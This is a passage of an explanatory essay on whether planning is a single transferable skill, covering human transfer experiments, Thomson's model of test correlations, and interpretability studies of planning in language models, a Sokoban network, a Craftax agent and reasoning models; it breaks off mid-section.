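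The players also did much better than the students on a test that requires hardly any look-ahead. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. The players answered 69% of such questions correctly, and the students answered 25%. Campitelli and colleagues expected this difference, because a chess player must also resist the first move that comes to mind. But it makes the Tower of London result harder to interpret. The players might have done better on that task because they look ahead better, check their answers more carefully or try harder on tests. They may also have had these strengths before they took up chess, and Campitelli and colleagues accept that their study cannot show what caused the difference.

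Studies that give people chess training avoid some of this uncertainty. Campitelli and colleagues cite a review which found that chess training improved mathematics, reading and school performance by an average of about a third of a standard deviation. They think such effects are small because chess has little in common with mathematics, and even less with reading.

### Identical elements

That explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth. In experiments published in 1901, people practised judging the areas of rectangles until they improved. They then judged larger shapes and other kinds of shapes, and much of the improvement did not carry over. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only when the two have identical elements.

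They left open what counts as an element. Mark Singley and John Anderson were more precise in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), where the elements are production rules, if-then rules like those in Soar. Someone using a word processor might have the rule "if the goal is to replace a word, then find the word, delete it and type the new one". Another rule might say which key deletes a word. On a word processor with different keys, the rule about the key is useless, but the first rule still applies. When Singley and Anderson taught people one text editor and then another, skill carried over best between editors that required many of the same rules. The shared rules were specific to editing and would not help with the Tower of Hanoi.

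This theory can explain any result unless researchers write down the rules before they see the results. All tasks that require replanning share a rule as vague as "if something doesn't work, try something else". The delivery driver and the programmer would both use it, but nobody would expect a week of driving around closed bridges to improve the programmer's work. More specific rules give predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

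#### The same puzzle with a different story

In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon tested whether changing a puzzle's story matters when its abstract structure stays the same. Their puzzles all had the structure of the Tower of Hanoi. In one, three monsters hold globes of different sizes and pass them to one another. In another, the monsters keep their globes but shrink or expand them. Every position and every legal move in one puzzle has a counterpart in the others, so anyone who can translate between them can reuse a solution.

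People found some versions of the puzzle far harder than others. They typically made little progress at first, then finished quickly once they could plan two moves together. Kotovsky and colleagues argued that people can plan this way only once they can apply the rules with little effort, because until then, checking whether a move is legal takes up the working memory they need for planning. The check is harder when people have to imagine a globe changing size than when they imagine one moving.

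Hayes and Simon found in earlier experiments that practice on one monster puzzle helped more with a second if both required the same kind of move, such as passing globes. Puzzles like these share a way of picturing and checking moves as well as an abstract structure. If two problems have the same structure, a computer can use the same search program for both, but a person who has solved one may not find the other easy.

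#### Naming a subgoal

Teaching can help people to recognise what two problems have in common. Richard Catrambone's *The Subgoal Learning Model* (1998) describes experiments in which students learned to solve probability problems from worked examples. One part of the solution was to find an average, which required first finding a total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 lawyers own no briefcase, 50 own one and 30 own two. The total is:

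(20 × 0) + (50 × 1) + (30 × 2) = 110

Dividing by 100 lawyers gives an average of 1.1. A student can memorise this as "multiply each pair, add the results and divide". She will then be stuck on a problem that lists an office's daily calls over five days as 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4, because there is nothing to multiply. A student who has learned that the first steps are meant to find a total can add the five numbers and divide 10 by 5.

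Catrambone gave some students examples with a label, such as "total number of briefcases", beside the steps for reaching a subgoal. These students did better than students without the label on new problems that required different steps to reach the same subgoal. He proposed that a label prompts students to group the steps and work out what they are for.

The old and new problems shared a subgoal, finding a total, and the labels made that subgoal easier to learn. The students transferred what they had learned to unfamiliar problems, but only within one kind of mathematics. Catrambone didn't show that they became better at setting subgoals in general, for example when planning a journey.

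### How three tasks can correlate without a common part

The transfer studies found specific knowledge that two tasks shared. People often take correlations between tests as evidence of a single, broader ability used in all of them. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained the positive correlations between mental tests by a general factor, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that similar correlations can arise without one.

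Suppose that people have nine separate abilities. Being good at one says nothing about being good at another, and people differ equally in each. Three tasks each depend on five of them, and a person's score on a task is the sum of those five abilities:

| Task | Abilities it depends on |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 |

If each ability has variance *v*, each score has variance 5*v*. Any two tasks have two abilities in common, so their covariance is 2*v*, and the correlation between them is:

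2*v* / 5*v* = 0.4

Every pair of tasks correlates at 0.4, although no ability contributes to all three. A psychologist who knew only the correlations could explain them with a single factor that correlates at √0.4, or about 0.63, with each task. This explanation fits the correlations perfectly, because multiplying any two tasks' correlations with the factor gives 0.4. She might call the factor "planning ability", but nobody has a part that corresponds to it. A statistical factor summarizes how scores vary across a group, whereas a mechanism consists of parts that operate inside each person.

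Thomson's model suits planning tests because they rarely measure only one ability. Dias and Seabra (2012), in *Executive demands of the Tower of London task in Brazilian teenagers*, note that a complex test may require several abilities. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* describes an unsettled debate about whether the Tower of London mainly measures high-level control, lower-level planning of steps, or working memory.

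More tests make the simplest version of Thomson's model less plausible. If ten tasks all correlated at 0.4 and no ability contributed to more than two of them, each task would need to share a separate set of abilities with each of the other nine. Each set would have to account for 40% of the task's variation, for an impossible total of 360%. The highest correlation all ten tasks could have with each other is one ninth, or about 0.11. So if many planning tests correlated strongly, some abilities would have to contribute to at least three of them.

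But this doesn't show that one ability contributes to all ten tasks. Suppose each task depends on a random 40% of a very large number of small abilities. Any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.4, but the chance that a given ability contributes to all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand.

Scores on two tests can also correlate because of something outside the mechanisms, such as age. In Mainz, Unterrainer and colleagues found that age accounted for about 13% of the variation in Tower of London scores after allowing for education and sex. If scores on a second test fell with age to the same extent and were otherwise unrelated to the first, the two tests would still correlate at about 0.13 in a group with the same spread of ages, even if ageing damaged two separate mechanisms.

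Even so, a real common component is a reasonable hypothesis. It explains the correlations more simply than a large collection of abilities that happen to overlap. Plausible candidates include working memory and the brain systems for cognitive control, which could limit performance on many tasks. Zook and colleagues found that fluid intelligence helped account for scores on both tower tasks. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits Thomson's model, because a test of fluid intelligence may itself depend on many abilities.

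### Changing one ability at a time

Experiments that change an ability can distinguish the two explanations better than more correlations can. In Thomson's example, they predict different results:

| What practice improves | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | Better | Better | No change |
| Ability 3 | Better | No change | Better |
| Ability 6 | No change | Better | Better |
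| A component common to all three tasks | Better | Better | Better |

In practice, it is hard to improve only one thing. A training course that improved abilities 1, 3 and 6 would raise all three scores and look like evidence for a common component. Researchers would need to test several narrow kinds of practice, and include a comparison group that spent as much time and effort on something else. If each kind of practice then improved all three tasks, that would favour a common component, while a mixed pattern like the one in the first three rows would favour Thomson's model.

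Records of how people solve the problems would help too. In *What's Special about Experiments as Contexts for Thinking*, Lave (1980) gave tailors problems like those they met in the shop or at school, then less and less familiar ones. She could not tell from changes in their scores what had carried over, so in a second set of tasks she recorded how they worked. If a person solves both towers by clearing one disc or bead at a time, they are more likely to be using a shared procedure than if they do this in one and guess in the other, even if the scores are the same in both cases.

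Researchers can also interfere with an ability while people use it, for example by asking them to remember a pattern of dots while solving a puzzle. If this makes both tower puzzles harder, but remembering a list of words does not, people probably use memory for positions in both. Researchers would then need to test whether this memory has any particular connection to planning. Remembering dots should also disrupt copying a pattern from memory, which requires no planning, and might hardly affect planning a meal. If so, someone with an excellent memory for positions would have an advantage on both tower puzzles, but we would have no reason to expect her to be good at planning meals.

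## Do trained neural networks contain one planning mechanism or many?

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them while it runs. This lets them come close to switching off one small part and seeing which planning tasks get harder, which psychologists can't do with a person's mind. If a single mechanism serves several planning tasks, damaging it should worsen performance on all of them.

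Most of the evidence comes from language models, which produce text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Their basic training teaches them to predict the next token. This training doesn't directly require a model to choose a later word before writing the words that lead up to it, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

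Language models pass each token through a stack of layers, which produce long lists of numbers called activations. Parts called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other parts process the information at each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many unrelated things.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method that avoids this problem. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

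The first step is to break the activations down into features, which are easier to interpret. To do this, researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate part of the model. In its simplest form, it takes a list of activations **h** and computes a much longer list **z**:

**z** = *f*(*W***h** + **b**)

The transcoder learns the numbers in *W* and **b**, and *f* is a simple function. Training pushes most entries of **z** to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The transcoder uses these features to predict the output of that part of the model. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If these are mostly about accountants, they might call it "accountant".

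The second step is to trace how the features influence one another. Suppose the "accountant" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that favours the word "an". It then adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that feature. A diagram of the strongest connections is a hypothesis about the circuit.

It is only a hypothesis because the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. The third step is therefore to suppress or boost a feature in the original model and see how its output changes. If the "accountant" feature helps produce "an", suppressing it should make "an" less likely.

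The method leaves a lot unexplained, including the behaviour of the attention heads. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to generate most of the line without planning the rhyme, and to select a rhyming word only when it reached the last word.

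Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme by activating features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like". The model thus represented its target word in advance, and this representation influenced the words before it, as the process reading of planning requires.

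Lindsey and colleagues tested whether this worked in a random sample of 25 other poems by boosting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem about moonlight ended with a "meadow's verdant green". But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

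### From "accountant" back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that:

1. causes the model to produce it, more than one token later;
2. causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and need that representation to write "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would make sense whatever the capital was, so the model would show forward planning but not backward planning.

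Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". All five models did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

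In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features were active before the article and fed into features that favoured "an". Setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". When Hanna and Ameisen took sentences that the models had got wrong and multiplied the features' activations by five, the models did much better, even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when the answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. Multiplying the activations of randomly chosen features didn't help.

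Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly. When they boosted the feature again while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of its influence must pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article.

They also found planning in arithmetic word problems. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" rather than "are" because the answer is 1. Smaller models could often work out the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

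#### The same models writing couplets

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. The largest Qwen-3 model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time. But its usual circuit looked more like improvisation, with little sign of planning for most of the second line. Then features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and caused attention heads to retrieve the sound to match from the first line.

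Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, or 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. This meets the first condition, because features at the end of one line affected a word at the end of the next.

The second condition requires the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme. The largest model originally completed one couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Suppose that, after a switch to words like "light", it had written "Hope flickers in the dead of night". The phrase "Hope flickers in the dead of" leads naturally to "night", whereas "Hope flickers where the shadows" does not.

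Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then had the models complete both while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. The intervention had changed the earlier words without making them fit the new rhyme any better.

In a small minority of couplets, however, a feature for a word such as "night" was active early enough for the model to prepare a short phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase containing the word.

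They conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities". Their explanation is that models first learn the kinds of planning that most improve their predictions. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly, so a small model may learn to plan for it and have too little capacity left to learn to plan couplets.

#### Do all models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" in *What's the plan?*. They studied how 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters rhymed and answered questions. To change a rhyme, they took the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in another, then added it at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

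"Universal" here means that Maar and colleagues found this kind of planning in every model they tested, not that one mechanism handles different planning tasks within a model.

Their result also depends on where they intervened. They could change the activations at the rhyming word or at the line break after it, and they used whichever worked better. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including the largest, changed theirs only when Ma and Rui altered the first line's rhyming word.

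That is weaker evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also has to look back at this word to find a rhyme. Maar and colleagues have separate evidence that models choose the earlier words of a line to suit its ending. When they removed the first line and the last word of the second, the models still restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. The subject could explain some of this, though, because a couplet about a bird's wing is quite likely to end with "sing" even if the model chose the word at the last moment.

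Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Their experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Gemma clearly differed from the other models, which can also write rhyming couplets.

### Planning some programs and improvising others

A single model can also plan on one task and improvise on a very similar one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that favoured "habit" affected only the choice of the last word, so this small model improvised a rhyme that Claude had planned.

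They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. By their criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They could not classify the other 36. In some ambiguous cases, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. In others, the supposedly planned token was already in the prompt, so the model might have been responding to that token rather than planning.

One of the planned programs sorts a list of school subjects by mark. Python numbers items from 0, so the program has to specify item 1 to sort by the mark, which is the second item. Features for "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces this instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

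The researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans. They also tested an earlier version, from before the model was trained to follow instructions, and it could already plan but was worse at choosing what to plan for. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning towards two different formulas, and when the researchers suppressed the plan for the wrong one, it wrote the correct program.

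### A shared motif or a shared circuit?

The successful cases resemble one another. In each, a representation of a later token helps to produce an earlier one:

| Model and task | Later token | Earlier token it helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | "rabbit" | "like" |
| Qwen-3 14B, choosing an article | "accountant" | "an" |
| Qwen-3 14B, choosing a verb | "1" | "is" |
| Gemma-2-2B, sorting a list | "1" | the comma before the sorting instruction |

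Hanna and Ameisen found that in Qwen-3, features for the planned word activate other features, which determine the words that lead up to it. They call this pattern a motif, which is an arrangement that recurs, possibly with different parts each time.

Tasks that share only a motif are like AlphaZero's chess and shogi instances, which run separate copies of the same procedure. Tasks that share a circuit use the same component, like tasks in Soar that all use its way of handling impasses. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence suggests that Qwen-3 does not use exactly the same circuit for all planning tasks, though the circuits may overlap. For instance, the "accountant" feature seems to represent the word whether or not the model is planning. Damaging it would probably affect many sentences about accountants, but we have no reason to expect it to affect planned rhymes.

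Researchers have found components that serve very different tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of its features represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model supplied the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998. Similar evidence from two planning tasks would show that they share a component.

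Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, compared rhyming with recalling facts in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper describes a pattern common to both tasks, in which early layers select an answer and later layers pass it on without correcting it, even if it is wrong. In Llama, five attention heads were important for more than one of the four rhyming prompts, but none of these was among the ten most important for recalling facts. The most important head also differed for each rhyme sound.

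This fits a shared template with different parts, but it is poor evidence about planning. Jacopin's revised version reports that changes at the line break have no effect in these models. The changes that had an effect were at the last token before the rhyming word, so the models may choose the rhyme only when they are about to write it. That would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition. The template also covers recalling that Paris is the capital of France, which involves no planning. Jacopin accepts that the template may just be how this kind of network works.

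### A network trained on a planning puzzle

Researchers have described planning in much more detail in a network of the kind that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Bush and colleagues concluded that such a network plans, and suggested that it searches from the boxes and the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of how the network's learned connections carry out this search.

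The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of them as path channels, which store planned movements. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box that reaches that square will go right.

The network builds its plan in several steps, some of which overlap:

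1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths near the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of connections, called plan-extension kernels, lengthen these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight paths over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing.
4. The same kernels carry negative numbers back along a blocked path. This weakens the path and lets an alternative take over.
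5. If a box could go in two directions from the same square, the stronger option suppresses the weaker one.

Suppose a target is two squares below a box and two to its right. The box could go down first or right first, and the network may begin both paths. If a wall blocks the downward path, negative numbers spread back from the wall towards the box, and the network switches to the path that goes right first. "Obstacle detection" and "replanning" describe this well, even on the process reading, because the network works out the new route from the layout.

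To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had kept from earlier steps. The share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the smaller number of other channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers could also make the network take a different action of their choice 86.3% of the time by changing the numbers in the channels for box movements.

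The kernels are a shared component, because the network uses the same ones on every square of every puzzle. Improving them should therefore help with many puzzles. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues made the kernels 1.4 times as strong, it could hold longer paths in place and solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

They also found such kernels in four other networks they had trained separately. We can reasonably expect another network with the same design and training to have them too, because it would share the causes that produced them in these networks. But the kernels extend paths for boxes and the player on a Sokoban board, and these results give no evidence that the network could use them to plan a chess game or a journey.

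### Giving a small agent a new goal

If a network has a general planner, it might be possible to give the planner a new goal without changing the rest of the network. This is hard to test in Sokoban because the goal is always to get the boxes onto the targets. *Searching for Goals* describes a test in Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a network of about 5 million parameters that had learned by trial and error.

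The researchers first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations by training simple programs called probes to predict goals the agent might be pursuing. The probes did well, but so did probes that used only the agent's input from the game, because the situation often made the best next action obvious. Using the probes to push the activations towards another goal did not make the agent pursue it.

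The second approach was to change the network's parameters. The researchers trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each copy for only one thing, such as killing cows or building bridges across water. They then gave the original agent the new values of the parameters that had changed most. Changing between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough to make it perform the new task as well as the retrained copy.

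The researchers thought it unlikely that the agent had a general planner with a replaceable goal, because different goals seemed to depend on different sets of parameters. Such a planner could explain why a small change redirects an agent, but they interpreted this agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range planning that they could redirect. If so, the transferred parameters might strengthen its tendency to attack any cow that appears.

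But they considered the evidence from this second approach inconclusive, and the first could have missed a goal that the agent represents in a more complicated way. A better test would put a cow on the far side of some water and transfer only the parameters for killing cows. If the agent built a bridge to reach the cow, that would suggest it was planning towards the new goal. An agent with only a reflex would probably walk to the water's edge and stop, or wander off.

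### How far do the results from small models reach?

Most of these networks are much smaller than leading commercial models. The largest Qwen-3 model whose circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced has 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested a model five times as large, but only on couplets. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, but it was Anthropic's lightweight option when it came out in 2024. These studies show that networks can plan in some tasks without using the same circuit for all of them, but they cannot show that larger models lack a shared planner.

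Larger models may well share more of their components across tasks. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active when a model read a paragraph with those active when it read a translation, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Planning components might also be shared more in larger models, though nobody has shown this for the planning tasks described here.

Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model use the information at the line break. Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B used it and that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did not. The two models differ in both design and training, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

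How a network is trained could strongly affect whether it learns to plan. When a language model learns from existing text, a wrong prediction does not change the text that follows. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model has more incentive to learn to plan if it must continue from its own mistakes, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network was trained this way and did learn to plan. The Craftax agent was also trained this way, but the researchers found no similar planner in it. Reinforcement learning may therefore encourage planning without guaranteeing it.

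Researchers could test whether a larger model has a shared planner by finding features or attention heads that carry plans in one task, then suppressing them in several others. As in the interference experiments on people, they would also need some tasks that require no planning. If suppressing them impaired rhymes, programs and travel plans but not simple recall, that would be good evidence of a shared planning component. Researchers would also have to examine the model's written output as well as its hidden activations, because many language models write out plans that can guide what they do next.

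## When a language model writes out subgoals and corrections, is it using one reusable skill?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, often at length, before they answer. The working can look very much like planning. A model may write "first I need to find the total", then "that is too high", then "wait, let me try something else", which we could describe as a subgoal, an obstacle and a new plan. Similar phrases appear when the model works on number puzzles, riddles and chemistry questions. They suggest that it uses one skill for all three, but it might also produce "wait" for different reasons in different tasks, having learned from people who would write the word in all of them.

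### What counts as a subgoal?

Researchers usually ask a second language model to find these behaviours in the text. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count how often each of four behaviours occurred in a response. Verification means checking a result, which amounts to obstacle detection when the check fails. Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another, which is close to replanning. The other two are subgoal setting and backward chaining, or working backwards from the goal.

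Two later teams used the label "subgoal setting" with different criteria. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, applied it to any response that breaks a complex problem into subtasks. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, split each response into steps and gave each step one label. They counted a step as subgoal setting only if the model wrote out an intermediate target before working on it.

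Suppose a model answers the earlier problem about lawyers and their briefcases by writing "Step 1: (20 × 0) + (50 × 1) + (30 × 2) = 110. Step 2: 110 / 100 = 1.1." This seems to fit Zhang and colleagues' definition, because it breaks the problem into two smaller ones. Under Pardinas and colleagues' instructions, both steps would count as ordinary forward reasoning, because neither states a target. If the model first wrote "let's start by finding the total number of briefcases", that sentence would probably count as a subgoal, although the calculation would be the same. Gandhi and colleagues required the text to propose an intermediate step explicitly, so the result might depend on how GPT-4o-mini interpreted "Step 1".

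The teams also report results in different units. The last column of the table shows how each team would score a 50-step response with one stated subgoal.

| Study | What counts as subgoal setting | Unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Explicitly proposing an intermediate step to aim for | Number per response | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Breaking a problem into smaller subtasks | Present (1) or absent (0) | 1, the maximum |
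| Pardinas and colleagues | Announcing an intermediate target before working on it | Share of steps | 2% |

Subgoals can therefore look rare in one study and very common in another, even if the models write in much the same way. Pardinas and colleagues found that subgoal setting made up 0.5% of the steps in their model's answers to competition mathematics before reinforcement learning and 1.4% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that planning behaviours (setting subgoals and summarising progress) contributed most to their models' success.

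In that conclusion, Zhang and colleagues use "contribution" to mean the fraction of a model's correct answers that contained a given behaviour, measured on problems the model could solve only after reinforcement learning. If 90% of the correct answers contained a subgoal, the contribution of subgoals would be 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if 90% of the wrong answers contained one too, and then the presence of a subgoal would not help predict whether an answer was right.

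A model can also keep using a behaviour after it stops describing it. Early in training, one of Gandhi and colleagues' models wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without describing the checks. Someone who counted only explicit comments would conclude that it was verifying less.

Labels on written reasoning therefore support only the weakest of the four claims about general planning skill, that the same description fits several tasks. Even that claim depends on whose criteria we use. To support a stronger one, researchers have to change the behaviour and see what else changes.

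### The Countdown experiment

Gandhi and colleagues did this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose the game because it depends more on solving problems than on knowing mathematics.

They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers. Both models did badly at first. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and by the end it solved about 60% of the puzzles, while Llama solved only about 30%. Qwen already showed more of all four behaviours than Llama before this training, and it verified and backtracked more as it improved. Llama did little of either throughout.

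To test whether the behaviours explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write solutions that used particular behaviours. They trained Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Model and priming | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no priming | About 60% |
| Llama, no priming | About 30% |
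| Llama, examples with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Llama, the same behaviours but only wrong solutions | The same as with the ordinary examples |
| Llama, examples with empty working or meaningless filler | About 30–35% |

The last row shows that extra text alone didn't help. The row above it is more surprising because Llama learned from wrong solutions. These examples could still help because they only had to teach Llama to make several attempts and check them. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the attempts that succeeded.

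A simple calculation shows why this could help so much in Countdown. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the model always recognises a correct result. Then the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, but the same habit would be less useful for planning a journey if the only way to discover a bad route were to drive it.

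The behaviours also responded differently to training. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. If the four were signs of a single skill, we might expect them to increase together. However, the two that weakened survived when Gandhi and colleagues paired either with backtracking alone. Every set of examples that taught any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama would have benefited from learning to set subgoals without it.

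Examples taken from Countdown might teach habits that work only there, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on mathematical texts from the web, which a larger Qwen model had rewritten as questions with worked answers. They trained one copy of Llama on texts with many instances of the four behaviours and another on texts with few. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first copy did about as well as Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

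This is some evidence for a shared component, because what Llama learned from one kind of material affected how well it learned another. But both kinds involved mathematics, and Llama still needed to practise Countdown, so the result doesn't support the strongest claim, that a planner does well in a new domain from its first attempts. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning in one domain improves performance in others. Gandhi and colleagues expect similar results outside mathematics, but think the behaviours that help will depend on the task. Because they tested only one game, they could show that the behaviours matter in Countdown, but not that one mechanism produces them in other tasks.

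### A direction for backtracking

If a model has one mechanism for changing course, researchers might turn it up or down in many tasks with the same adjustment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using three small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They used 500 tasks in ten categories, including spatial puzzles, probability and lateral thinking, and asked GPT-4o to mark the passages where a model backtracked.

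One of their examples is a riddle about something that has cities, forests and rivers, yet contains no houses, trees or water. The written reasoning first considers a city without residential buildings. It continues, "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and GPT-4o labelled this sentence as backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

The researchers then compared the models' activations:

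**v** = (average activation in backtracking passages) − (average activation overall)

The result, **v**, is called a steering vector. If the average in backtracking passages were (3, 1) and the overall average were (1, 1), **v** would be (2, 0), and adding it would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The models backtracked more when Venhoff and colleagues added the vector during 50 new tasks, and less when they subtracted it.

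We should expect this result if the tasks share a component for backtracking, but we might also find it if they don't. Suppose a model used the direction (1, 0) for backtracking in probability problems and a separate direction, (0, 1), for riddles. Adding their average, (0.5, 0.5), would push the model towards backtracking in both. Venhoff and colleagues combined all ten categories in one vector, so they could have combined several separate mechanisms.

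They did compare the directions for different behaviours, using cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarities were mostly low, although the directions for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty were moderately alike. Backtracking therefore seems to be at least partly separate from other behaviours that reasoning models show, such as recalling facts. Venhoff and colleagues did not look for a direction for subgoal setting. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that wasn't there, which could have made the directions less accurate.

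#### Where the direction comes from

A reasoning model usually begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained specifically to reason. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the backtracking direction already exists in the base model. They gave the same written reasoning to the base model Llama-3.1-8B and to a reasoning model built from it, and calculated a steering vector from each. They used activations from roughly ten tokens before the backtracking, so that each vector would reflect what led up to the change of approach.

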